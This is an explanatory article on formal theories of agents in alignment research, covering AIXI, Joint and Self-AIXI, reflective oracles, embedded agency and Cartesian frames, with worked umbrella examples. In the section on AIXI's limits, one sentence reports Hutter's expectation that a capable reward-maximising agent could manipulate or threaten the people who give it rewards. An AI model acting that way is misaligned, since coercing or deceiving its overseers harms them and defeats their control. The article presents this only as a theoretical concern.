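# What formal theories of agents in alignment research start from: histories, random variables, partitions and frames

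## What does a formal theory of agents start from?

A formal theory of agents is a mathematical description of systems that choose actions based on what those actions lead to. Economists and AI researchers have long used such theories to define rational choice. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, use them to reason about systems more capable than any they can yet examine. The survey *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four respects in which researchers did not understand what it is "to optimize realistic goals in physical environments".

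Several research programs start from different mathematical objects. Marcus Hutter, who devised the idealised learning agent AIXI, starts from action-observation histories, the sequences of actions an agent has taken and observations it has received. Vanessa Kosoy also starts from these histories, but allows a belief about what comes next to be a set of probability distributions, as in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), written with Alexander Appel. John Wentworth and David Lorell start from random variables, which are quantities with uncertain values. Their *Natural Latents* (2025) is about finding variables that agents with different models of the world can translate into one another. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from Cartesian frames, tables that combine an agent's options with an environment's, and later from partitions,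 which divide a set of possibilities into non-overlapping parts.

### Primitive and derived notions

The primitive objects of a formal theory are the ones it takes as given. Everything else in the theory is derived from them. In school geometry, a point is primitive and a circle is derived, because a circle is defined as all the points at the same distance from a centre. A geometer can use this definition to explain why circles have their properties, measure how far a lopsided curve is from being a circle, and show that a square isn't one. None of this is possible for points, because geometry doesn't define them.

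If a theory starts with an agent and an environment, whatever is assigned the role of agent counts as one. In AIXI's framework, for example, a policy gives an action for each action-observation history. A rule that always presses the same button is therefore a legitimate policy, and nothing in the framework disqualifies the thing that follows it from being an agent. A theory that derives the notion of an agent from other concepts provides a test that some things, such as a stone, can fail.

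Garrabrant makes a related case in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. Traditional models treat the agent and the environment as primitive, with a simple and stable relation of inputs to outputs. Garrabrant prefers to derive inputs, outputs and time, because derived notions are easier to approximate and depend less on where a modeller draws the boundary of the agent. For example, a speaker's output could be the movement of the mouth or the words. If outputs are primitive, the modeller has to choose between these before starting, and each choice gives a different model. Garrabrant instead considers every fact about the world that the agent can force to be true or false. These facts include both the movement and the words, so the choice matters much less.

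A theory can also avoid assuming belief at the start. The host of the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced an interview with Garrabrant using the example of a chess game, in which your next move affects the outcome, my guess about your move affects mine, and my move affects yours. Garrabrant's work on partitions is an attempt to model such dependencies without "baking in primitive notions" of belief or agency.

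Garrabrant openly states that Cartesian frames still make one large assumption, that the agent can choose freely from a set of options. The theory can derive what an agent controls, but it cannot explain what choosing is. A theory can also make too few assumptions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss a proposal by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. They grant that this seems to capture every problem that arises from an agent being inside its world, but they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

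### Sets, functions and type signatures

All these programs share some basic vocabulary. A set is a collection of things. For a person deciding about an umbrella, the set of actions A might be {umbrella, none} and the set of outcomes O might be {dry, wet}. A function is a rule that gives, for each member of one set, exactly one member of another. The notation A→O stands for functions from actions to outcomes, and here there are four of them:

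- umbrella leads to dry, none leads to wet (an ordinary rainy day);
- both lead to dry (a sunny day);
- both lead to wet (a storm that no umbrella can handle);
- umbrella leads to wet, none leads to dry (hard to picture, but a function all the same).

A probability distribution over a set gives each member a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for dry and 0.3 for wet, and the numbers add up to 1. An uncertain person's belief would be a function from actions to distributions over outcomes rather than to single outcomes.

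A type signature states what kind of thing goes into a function and what kind comes out, and leaves open which rule connects them. Functions can themselves go in. Garrabrant's short post *(A → B) → A* proposes a signature of this sort as "the type of agency". With O for outcomes in place of B, it is

(A→O)→A.

The input is a function from actions to outcomes, and the output is an action. Garrabrant called the post a rant and warned that it would contain type errors. The post also lets readers interpret the arrows as either functions or causes, and the two interpretations don't apply to the same things.

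On the functional reading, an agent takes in a belief about what each action would lead to and returns an action. The standard example is argmax, which takes in a function from options to scores and returns the option with the highest score. Mathematicians studied such operations independently of alignment research. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) calls them selection functions and credits most of the theory to Escardó and Oliva. In that paper, argmax returns a set of options, since several can tie for the highest score.

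The umbrella case has four possible beliefs and only two actions, so any rule with this signature must give the same action for at least two beliefs. The same is true whenever there is more than one outcome, because there are then more beliefs (functions from actions to outcomes) than actions. Garrabrant derives this from a theorem of Lawvere's and describes the arrows of agency as "lossy", meaning that an observer who sees only the action cannot always infer the belief.

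But the functional reading is too broad. A rule that ignores its input and always returns "umbrella" has the right signature, as a commenter pointed out under Garrabrant's post, and so does a rule that always picks the worst option.

On the causal reading, the arrows stand for causes, so the fact that an action leads to an outcome causes the action. The person takes the umbrella because it keeps off the rain. This looks like causation running backwards in time. Garrabrant accepts that description in *Saving Time* (2021), an essay that MIRI published, and calls an agent "a mechanism through which the future is able to affect the past". Separating the consequences from a model of them resolves the paradox. The abstract model comes first, then the choice, then the physical consequences.

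This reading can be tested by experiment. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who runs a sprinkler because it makes the grass green. To check that this effect is driving the watering, we could replace the lawn with grass that needs less water and see whether he waters less. *Discovering agents* formalises this idea by defining agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the way their actions influence the world changes. Someone who carries an umbrella out of habit, and would keep carrying it even if it no longer kept off the rain, fails this causal test despite fitting the functional signature.

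The readings also treat mistakes differently. A function from actions to outcomes can represent a false belief. For example, a person who doesn't know their umbrella leaks takes it because they predict it will keep them dry, and they get wet. On the functional reading, nothing has gone wrong, because the rule received a belief and returned an action. On the causal reading, the real relation between umbrellas and dryness is supposed to cause the choice, and it can do so only if the person's model stays accurate as the world changes.

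The causal test also starts from primitive objects, since somebody has to choose the variables. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the sprinkler breaks, Jones has no agency relative to a model that contains only the watering and the grass, though Jones may still be free to walk around the garden.

### The boundary and the embedded agent

To use argmax, an agent needs a function from its actions to their results. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is such a function, with button presses as inputs and pixels as outputs, so Alexei can compare inputs. He is outside the game, can hold every possible version of it in mind, and never has to think about his own brain. They call such agents dualistic. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from matter, and also use the video game comparison.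 Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's fixed policy.

A second character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is treated as part of the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications for such an agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. They stress that the four are entangled. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which events count as the agent's output.

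The signature (A→O)→A is hard to apply to Emmy because it requires an outcome for each possible action, and she will take only one. Which one she takes is a fact about the world like any other. The outcomes of the other actions are usually estimated with conditional probability, which divides the probability of "this action and that outcome" by the probability of the action. If Emmy knows that she will not take the action, both probabilities are zero and the division is undefined.

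Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent reasoning logically about its own actions can reach a wrong answer, which is worse than reaching none. Their agent is a program whose only goal is money, and it must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the five. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system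 that can prove "if P has a proof, then P" can also prove P. The proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the five. More time does not correct the error, because the agent never takes the ten and so never finds out what it was worth.

The embedded agency problem is how an agent like Emmy could reason well, and most of the programs hope to solve all or part of it. Some recent work models the agent as part of its world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer whose state changes carry out the agent's computation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, replace the environment with a "universe" that includes the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions along with everything else. Garrabrant's frames keep a boundary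 between agent and environment but give no single boundary special status, since many different frames can divide the same set of possible worlds.

### A person, an umbrella and the weather

One small example, adapted from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, is enough to compare these starting points. An agent either carries an umbrella or does not, and it either rains or does not. The probabilities are invented.

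It rains with probability 0.3. A person looks outside and, with probability 0.9, carries an umbrella if it is raining and leaves it behind if it is not. With probability 0.1, the person does the opposite. These two probabilities are the same whether or not it rains. The probability that it rains and the person carries an umbrella is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes are calculated in the same way.

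In a variant, the weather is as before, but the person has to choose without seeing it, so the choice cannot depend on it. The last column of the table shows this case for someone who still carries an umbrella with overall probability 0.34.

| Outcome | After looking | Without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 0.27 | 0.102 |
| Umbrella, sun | 0.07 | 0.238 |
| No umbrella, rain | 0.03 | 0.198 |
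| No umbrella, sun | 0.63 | 0.462 |

The person who looks at the sky matches the weather on 90 days in 100, and the person who does not look matches it on about 56. The example doesn't specify what the person wants, since no outcome has a score. It also doesn't specify why the person who looks fails on the other 10 days. They may have misread the sky, or read it correctly and forgotten the umbrella, and the four probabilities are the same either way.

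## What is an agent in a theory built on histories of actions and observations?

Unlike the four probabilities in the umbrella table, Hutter's model specifies from the start who chooses, when they choose and what they want. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined two older theories to define an agent called AIXI. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives a way to predict the next symbol of a sequence without knowing the probabilities that generate it.

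### Cycles of actions and percepts

The model has a finite set of actions and a finite set of percepts. A percept consists of an observation, such as the look of the sky, and a numerical reward. In cycle t, the agent outputs an action aₜ, and then the environment returns a percept eₜ. The string a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ is the action-observation history.

A policy π takes an action-observation history and returns an action, or probabilities over actions. An environment ν takes such a history and the latest action, and returns probabilities for the next percept. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) pictures them as two computers joined by two tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and the other carries percepts back. Each computer also has a private work tape.

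In this theory, the agent is whichever of the two computers receives a reward. Without rewards, their roles are symmetric. Each reads one string and writes another, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish the agent from the environment. Hutter points out this symmetry and breaks it with the reward, arguing that humans will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what is good.

### The environment as a chronological semimeasure

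Multiplying the probabilities of successive percepts gives the probability of a whole string of them:

ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × … × ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

The double bar separates what the environment produces from the actions, which are supplied from outside it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, warn that the expression is not a conditional probability, because the environment ν assigns no probabilities to actions.

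In the umbrella example, the person who looks at the sky carries an umbrella with probability 0.34, and the probability that it rains and they carry one is 0.27. The conditional probability of rain given an umbrella is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, so a neighbour who sees the umbrella should expect rain. But carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain, and the environment gives rain a probability of 0.3 whichever action we plug in. It also gives probabilities for what follows actions that the agent is certain never to take, so the division by zero that troubled Emmy, the embedded agent, doesn't come up.

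"Chronological" means that a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones, so actions after cycle t cannot change the probability of the first t percepts. This rules out a world where it rains in the morning because the person will leave the umbrella at home in the afternoon. It also rules out a forecaster who reacts today to the agent's choice tomorrow, unless the forecaster is guessing from what the agent has already done.

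"Semimeasure" means that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. In symbols,

ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) ≥ Σ ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ || a₁…aₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts eₜ₊₁ and the inequality holds for every next action aₜ₊₁. After some action, for example, an environment might give rain 0.3 and sun 0.6, with 0.1 missing.

The gap exists because Hutter's hypotheses about the world are computer programs. Some programs print percepts for a while and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, as Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so a theory that covers every program has to include them.

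### The umbrella as policies and environments

Let the reward be 1 when umbrella and weather match (umbrella in rain, no umbrella in sun) and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that the person chooses blind. There is a single cycle, in which an action comes first and then a percept containing the weather and the reward. With the invented probabilities from before, the environment is:

- ν(rain, 1 || umbrella) = 0.3 and ν(sun, 0 || umbrella) = 0.7;
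- ν(rain, 0 || none) = 0.3 and ν(sun, 1 || none) = 0.7.

Always carrying an umbrella earns 0.3 on average, and never carrying one earns 0.7. The person who carries one with probability 0.34 without looking earns an average of 0.34 × 0.3 + 0.66 × 0.7, or 0.564. Randomising cannot earn more on average than the better of the two fixed choices.

Looking first takes an extra cycle, because the agent always moves before the environment does. The agent's only available first action is to open the curtains, and the percept that follows shows the weather with a reward of 0. A policy now has to give an action for each of two observations, so there are four deterministic policies.

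| If it is raining | If it is sunny | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | none | 1 |
| none | none | 0.7 |
| umbrella | umbrella | 0.3 |
| none | umbrella | 0 |

The person in the original example still fails on 10 days in 100 after looking, and the modeller has to decide whether they forgot the umbrella or misread the sky. If they forgot, the observation was correct and the failure belongs to the policy, which is partly random. A better policy would score 1. If they misread the sky, the failure belongs to the environment, which includes their eyes and shows the wrong weather one time in ten. The person is then already following the best possible policy, which scores 0.9.

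The number of deterministic policies grows quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions three times and receives one of two possible observations after each of the first two choices. A policy needs one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible pairs of observations. That is seven choices between two actions, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. (A policy doesn't have to look up its own past actions because, as Hutter notes, it can reconstruct them.) A fourth decision raises the number of policies to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and a fifth to 2³¹, more than two billion. The agent Hutter has in mind receives something like video images, and its lifetime is far too short for every possible input to occur even once.

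### AIXI's beliefs and its plan

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. Its belief is a weighted sum over all the environments whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below:

ξ(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ).

For a given string of actions, the formula multiplies the probability that each environment gives to the string of percepts by that environment's weight, then adds up the results. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. This weighting is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

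The agent then updates the weights by Bayes's rule as it makes observations. If it rains, the weight of an environment that gave rain a probability of 0.9 triples relative to the weight of one that gave it 0.3. The weight of an environment in which it never rains falls to zero.

AIXI chooses its action in cycle t with the expectimax formula, where m is the last cycle of its life, rₜ is the reward in cycle t and each bracket after an operation names what it ranges over:

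aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ || a₁…aₘ).

The calculation works backwards from the last cycle. For every possible history up to that cycle, it averages the total reward over the percepts that could follow each action, and selects the action with the highest average. It then does the same for each earlier cycle back to the present, assuming that the later choices will be the best ones. Each max is a choice by the agent, and each Σ averages over something the agent doesn't control.

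The value depends on the order of the max over actions and the sum over the weather. If the person in the known umbrella environment chooses blind, the max comes first, and the value is the larger of 0.3 and 0.7. If the person looks before choosing, the sum comes first, and the value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. Looking is therefore worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

No computer can do AIXI's version of this calculation, because ξ is uncomputable. Hutter also constructed a computable version, AIXItl, that outperforms any other agent whose program has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and can back up its choices with a proof of how much reward to expect. Its computation time is on the order of t × 2^l per cycle, so it is practical only for toy problems.

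### What the picture contains and what it leaves out

The agent in this theory has one output channel and one input channel, both fixed. Time advances in fixed steps, and the environment waits for each action. The agent receives its goal as a number through the input channel. The policy never changes, and experience affects the agent only by lengthening the history of actions and observations that the policy takes as input.

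AIXI's planning rule fits Garrabrant's signature (A→O)→A, but the theory's general notion of an agent is just a policy, which requires no beliefs or planning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) similarly finds that reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents with rewards, has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

The agent has no body, and Hutter discusses a problem with giving it one. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stop for good before it has learned to recharge. Hutter concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, much as animals have reflexes and a protected childhood.

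In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. If no percept arrives, the policy has no input and there is no next action. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

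Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can change whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it if they lie between −1 and 0. In the umbrella example, rewards of 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch rank the four policies as before, but give the person a reason to prefer that the percepts stop. Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives, whatever the true danger. It "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", since it may still believe that actions it has never tried are deadly.

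Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, which turns one semimeasure into a set of possible distributions, as in Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses. If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, an agent that assumes the worst distribution in the set assigns policies the same values as before. This is because the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, the same as death.

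Copies of the agent cause a different problem. Wyeth and Hutter point out in their paper on embeddedness that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a world that contains a second AIXI isn't among its hypotheses. Even a simpler agent in this framework has difficulty with a copy of itself, for example in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Hutter models simultaneous moves by making the percept independent of the agent's latest action. The copy is then equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent does, so the agent defects. Meulemans and colleagues object that an identical copy will make the same choice, so an agent that takes this into account does better by cooperating. Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI,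 two variants that also predict the agent's own actions, drop the assumption that the agent is separate from what it predicts.

The reward signal also limits which goals the agent can have. Someone might want their garden watered after they move away, even though they will never learn whether it was. AIXI cannot have such a goal, because it values only the rewards it receives in its percepts. Hutter expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to raise its rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who give them.

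Partly for such reasons, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to each complete action-observation history. This allows many more goals, though not all of them are usable. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button in cycle t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more cycle before pressing always gives more utility, so there is no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that the distant future can make only a small difference. The new utility function still doesn't help the person who has moved away, however. If the watered and the unwatered garden lead to the same percepts after the same actions, the agent has to value them equally.

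### What the assumptions make possible

Since nothing in the world can interfere with the policy, every pairing of a policy and an environment has a definite expected reward. The theory's optimality theorems compare these expected rewards, and it is unclear how to define them for an agent like Emmy. The theory assumes little else about the environment, mainly that its probabilities are computable. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees a state containing everything relevant, or that situations recur. Hutter instead treats the whole action-observation history as the state, so every state occurs at most once.

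This is enough to prove strong results about learning. When actions have no effect and the task is only to predict a string of zeros and ones, Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error over an infinite future. The expected sum of the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities is at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source, plus a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, that is about 350 plus the constant. AIXI's predictions also converge to the truth, but only for the actions it takes.

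AIXI's optimality result holds only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments with AIXI's weights. AIXI need not do best in any particular environment, and Hutter shows with a simple example that no agent could do best in all of them. In one world, the first action "1" leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, and "0" leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In another world the outcomes are swapped, so any first action leads to hell in one of the two worlds.

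Leike and Hutter raise a more damaging objection to the weights, which depend on program length and therefore on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for prediction, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. For AIXI, it can determine how the agent acts. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates.

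Suppose the chosen policy is to carry an umbrella every day without looking, and AIXI expects an average reward of 0.3 from it. With the construction's one free parameter set to 0.1, the normal environments keep about 9% of the weight, so AIXI expects at most about 0.09 from deviating and carries the umbrella. The feared environment makes the same predictions as the normal ones for an agent that always carries, so its weight never falls, and AIXI never learns that leaving the umbrella at home would earn 0.7.

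Hutter had proved AIXI Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter also show that this doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of language, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

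Later work has kept the framework but changed the agent. An agent that never explores at random can stay stuck with suboptimal actions, and a 2011 theorem of Lattimore and Hutter shows that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible value in the long run in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward but occasionally takes a random one. Unlike all earlier agents with comparable guarantees, AIQI predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. For any margin, its parameters can be set so that the value it achieves eventually stays within that margin of the best possible.

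"Best possible" here means the best the agent can do given its history so far. An agent that chose hell in the first cycle counts as optimal from the second cycle on, because no policy could do better there.

The theorem also requires that AIQI's hypotheses about its future rewards include the true one, and those rewards depend on what AIQI itself will do. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can consult about other programs that also use it.

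## What changes when the agent's own actions are part of what it predicts?

AIQI has to predict its own behaviour, but AIXI does not, because its hypotheses are environments, which take actions as inputs. The alternative is to use a joint distribution over the whole string a₁e₁a₂e₂… and predict the actions too. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter suggested exploring this by treating actions as random variables and then conditioning on them. Using a joint distribution removes one of AIXI's guarantees and can lead an agent to cooperate where it would defect under AIXI's framework.

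### Converting one object into the other

Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness, define a map in each direction. The map "dual" combines an environment ν and a policy π into a joint distribution, by multiplying probabilities in the order in which things happen:

dual(ν, π)(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × … × π(aₜ | a₁e₁…eₜ₋₁) × ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

The map "env" goes the other way. It takes a joint distribution P and keeps only the factors for percepts:

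env(P)(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) = P(e₁ | a₁) × P(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × … × P(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

Each factor is now an ordinary conditional probability, so computing it requires a division. The person who chooses without looking at the sky carries an umbrella with probability 0.34, so the dual map gives "umbrella, rain" a probability of 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.102, as in the last column of the earlier table. The env map divides 0.102 by 0.34 and 0.198 by 0.66, which recovers the 0.3 probability of rain with or without an umbrella. The environment doesn't determine the policy, since a person who carried an umbrella half the time would yield the same one. For a person who never carries an umbrella, env is undefined because it would have to divide by zero.

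The person who looks first is harder to handle. If we write the umbrella before the weather, as in the table, env gives rain a probability of about 0.79 after an umbrella and 0.05 without one. An agent that planned with this environment would leave the umbrella at home every day and expect to match the weather 95 times in 100, but it would match it only 70 times. The error arises because the string omits the fact that the person saw the sky before choosing. If we write the sky first, env gives rain its usual probability of 0.3.

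### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI starts from Solomonoff's mixture, which is built like AIXI's mixture but from joint distributions instead of environments. Wyeth and Hutter apply env to this mixture, and the agent plans with the result as AIXI plans with its own mixture.

AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses only in response to percepts. Joint AIXI also updates on its own actions, so a hypothesis gains weight if it gave a high probability to the action that the agent takes.

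Suppose a traveller wakes up in one of two countries and thinks them equally likely (the numbers are again invented). In the wet country it rains with probability 0.8 and people carry umbrellas with probability 0.9. In the dry country both probabilities are 0.1. If the hypotheses are environments, rain has a probability of 0.45 whatever the traveller does. If they are joint distributions, the traveller's own umbrella is evidence about the country. Carrying it raises the probability of the wet country to 0.9 and the probability of rain to 0.73. Leaving it behind lowers them to 0.1 and 0.17.

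A traveller who only wants sunshine and doesn't mind carrying things would be indifferent about taking an umbrella if they reasoned like AIXI. If they reasoned like Joint AIXI, they would leave it at home, because leaving it there is good news about the weather. This follows the rule of evidential decision theory, which is to choose the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Wyeth and Hutter describe Joint AIXI's belief as encoding a kind of evidential decision theory.

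The order of operations matters. If we apply env to each hypothesis before mixing them, actions no longer shift the weights, and the traveller is back at 0.45. Wyeth and Hutter show that this third mixture dominates the other two, meaning it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that either of them gives it.

Domination secures learning, and Joint AIXI's mixture lacks it in a very simple case. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, and each percept copies the action. AIXI's hypotheses include this environment. If the environment's shortest program has 10 bits, AIXI's mixture gives a string of correct copies a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the string grows. That probability is the product of the probabilities AIXI gives each correct copy in turn, so at most ten of them can be as low as one half. AIXI's predictions must therefore approach certainty, whatever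 the actions are.

Joint AIXI's mixture has no such lower bound. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability of a correct copy keeps dropping below a constant less than 1. The probability of the whole string of copies then falls to zero. A joint hypothesis must predict the actions as well as the percepts, so "the percept copies the action" is only half of one, and its weight depends on how well the other half predicts the actions.

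Normalising the mixture repairs this. At each step, we divide the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their total so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent's predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right copy and the wrong one, so the original mixture must already have been giving the wrong copy a vanishing probability. Its error was that the two probabilities added up to less than 1. If we interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, Joint AIXI would have repeatedly expected that its percepts might stop. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalising helps as much when the environment is random, but they leave the question open.

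No computer program could generate the sequence of actions that causes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its own hypotheses, which made it difficult to assume anything useful about its actions. They point out that Joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence, and that nobody knows whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. The theorem therefore shows that Joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, but not that Joint AIXI would go wrong.

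### Bringing the agent within its own hypotheses

The adversary would be unnecessary if the agent's hypotheses included its own behaviour. Game theorists have studied a version of this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked under what conditions players who learn about one another come to predict one another correctly. They do if each player gives some positive probability to what the others really do, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet. Meulemans and colleagues explain why with two players who each choose the best response to their beliefs. Suppose the second player's hypotheses omit the first player's strategy. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and so perhaps the second player's strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's hypotheses. Adding that strategy may in turn change the first player's, so the same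 problem can recur.

A reflective oracle resolves this circularity. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?", including questions about programs that use the same oracle. An oracle that never answered at random couldn't do this, because someone could write a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will carry an umbrella and then does the opposite. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly q. Suppose the program queries whether it will carry an umbrella with probability greater than one half. Always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program carries an umbrella with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is consistent with what the program does.

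*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. Players who don't know the game can also come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from one's beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. An ordinary computer can approximate a suitable oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell when they have.

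AIXI with a reflective oracle, or reflective AIXI, no longer has to treat its own actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter call it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. The one serious limitation they see is that reflective AIXI still has unbounded computing power, so it is unclear how the theory applies to an agent that improves itself.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, models its own behaviour explicitly. It has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the policy mixture predicts. This is planning one step ahead, but the policy mixture learns from the resulting actions and comes to predict an agent that plans one step ahead. Planning one step on top of that prediction amounts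 to planning two steps ahead, and so on without limit.

Catt et al. proved that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's behaviour under two assumptions. The first is that its policy mixture covers its actual policy, which they did not establish. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. have since satisfied this assumption using reflective oracles. The second is, roughly, that departing from its predicted behaviour doesn't lead the agent to situations where it expects to waste much larger opportunities.

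The umbrella example shows how the second assumption can fail. Every morning a person can either leave at once without an umbrella, a choice that matches the weather with probability 0.7, or open the curtains before deciding. Suppose their model of themselves predicts that they would choose at random after looking. Looking then seems worth only 0.5, so they leave at once. They would in fact choose correctly after looking, because that choice is a single step from the reward, but they never look, so they never find out. Kim and Lee remove the assumption by adding random exploration. A person who sometimes opens the curtains at random will see themselves make the right choice, and the predicted value of looking will rise towards 1.

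### Beliefs about universes

Self-AIXI uses one mixture for its beliefs about its policy, which only its actions change, and another for its beliefs about the environment, which only its percepts change. Meulemans and colleagues replace both with a single mixture over "universes", joint distributions over actions and percepts that cover the agent as well as its surroundings. They call an agent with such beliefs an embedded Bayesian agent.

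To choose an action, the agent extracts an environment from its mixture of universes. Meulemans and colleagues update the mixture's weights on the agent's actions as well as its percepts, which makes the reasoning evidential. Updating on percepts alone would have made it causal and left the traveller at 0.45. They chose the evidential version partly because it opens new ways to cooperate, and partly because current foundation models, which learn to predict a sequence, estimate conditional probabilities in the same way. Conditioning on a history means dividing by its probability, so the mixture must give every action-observation history a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty.

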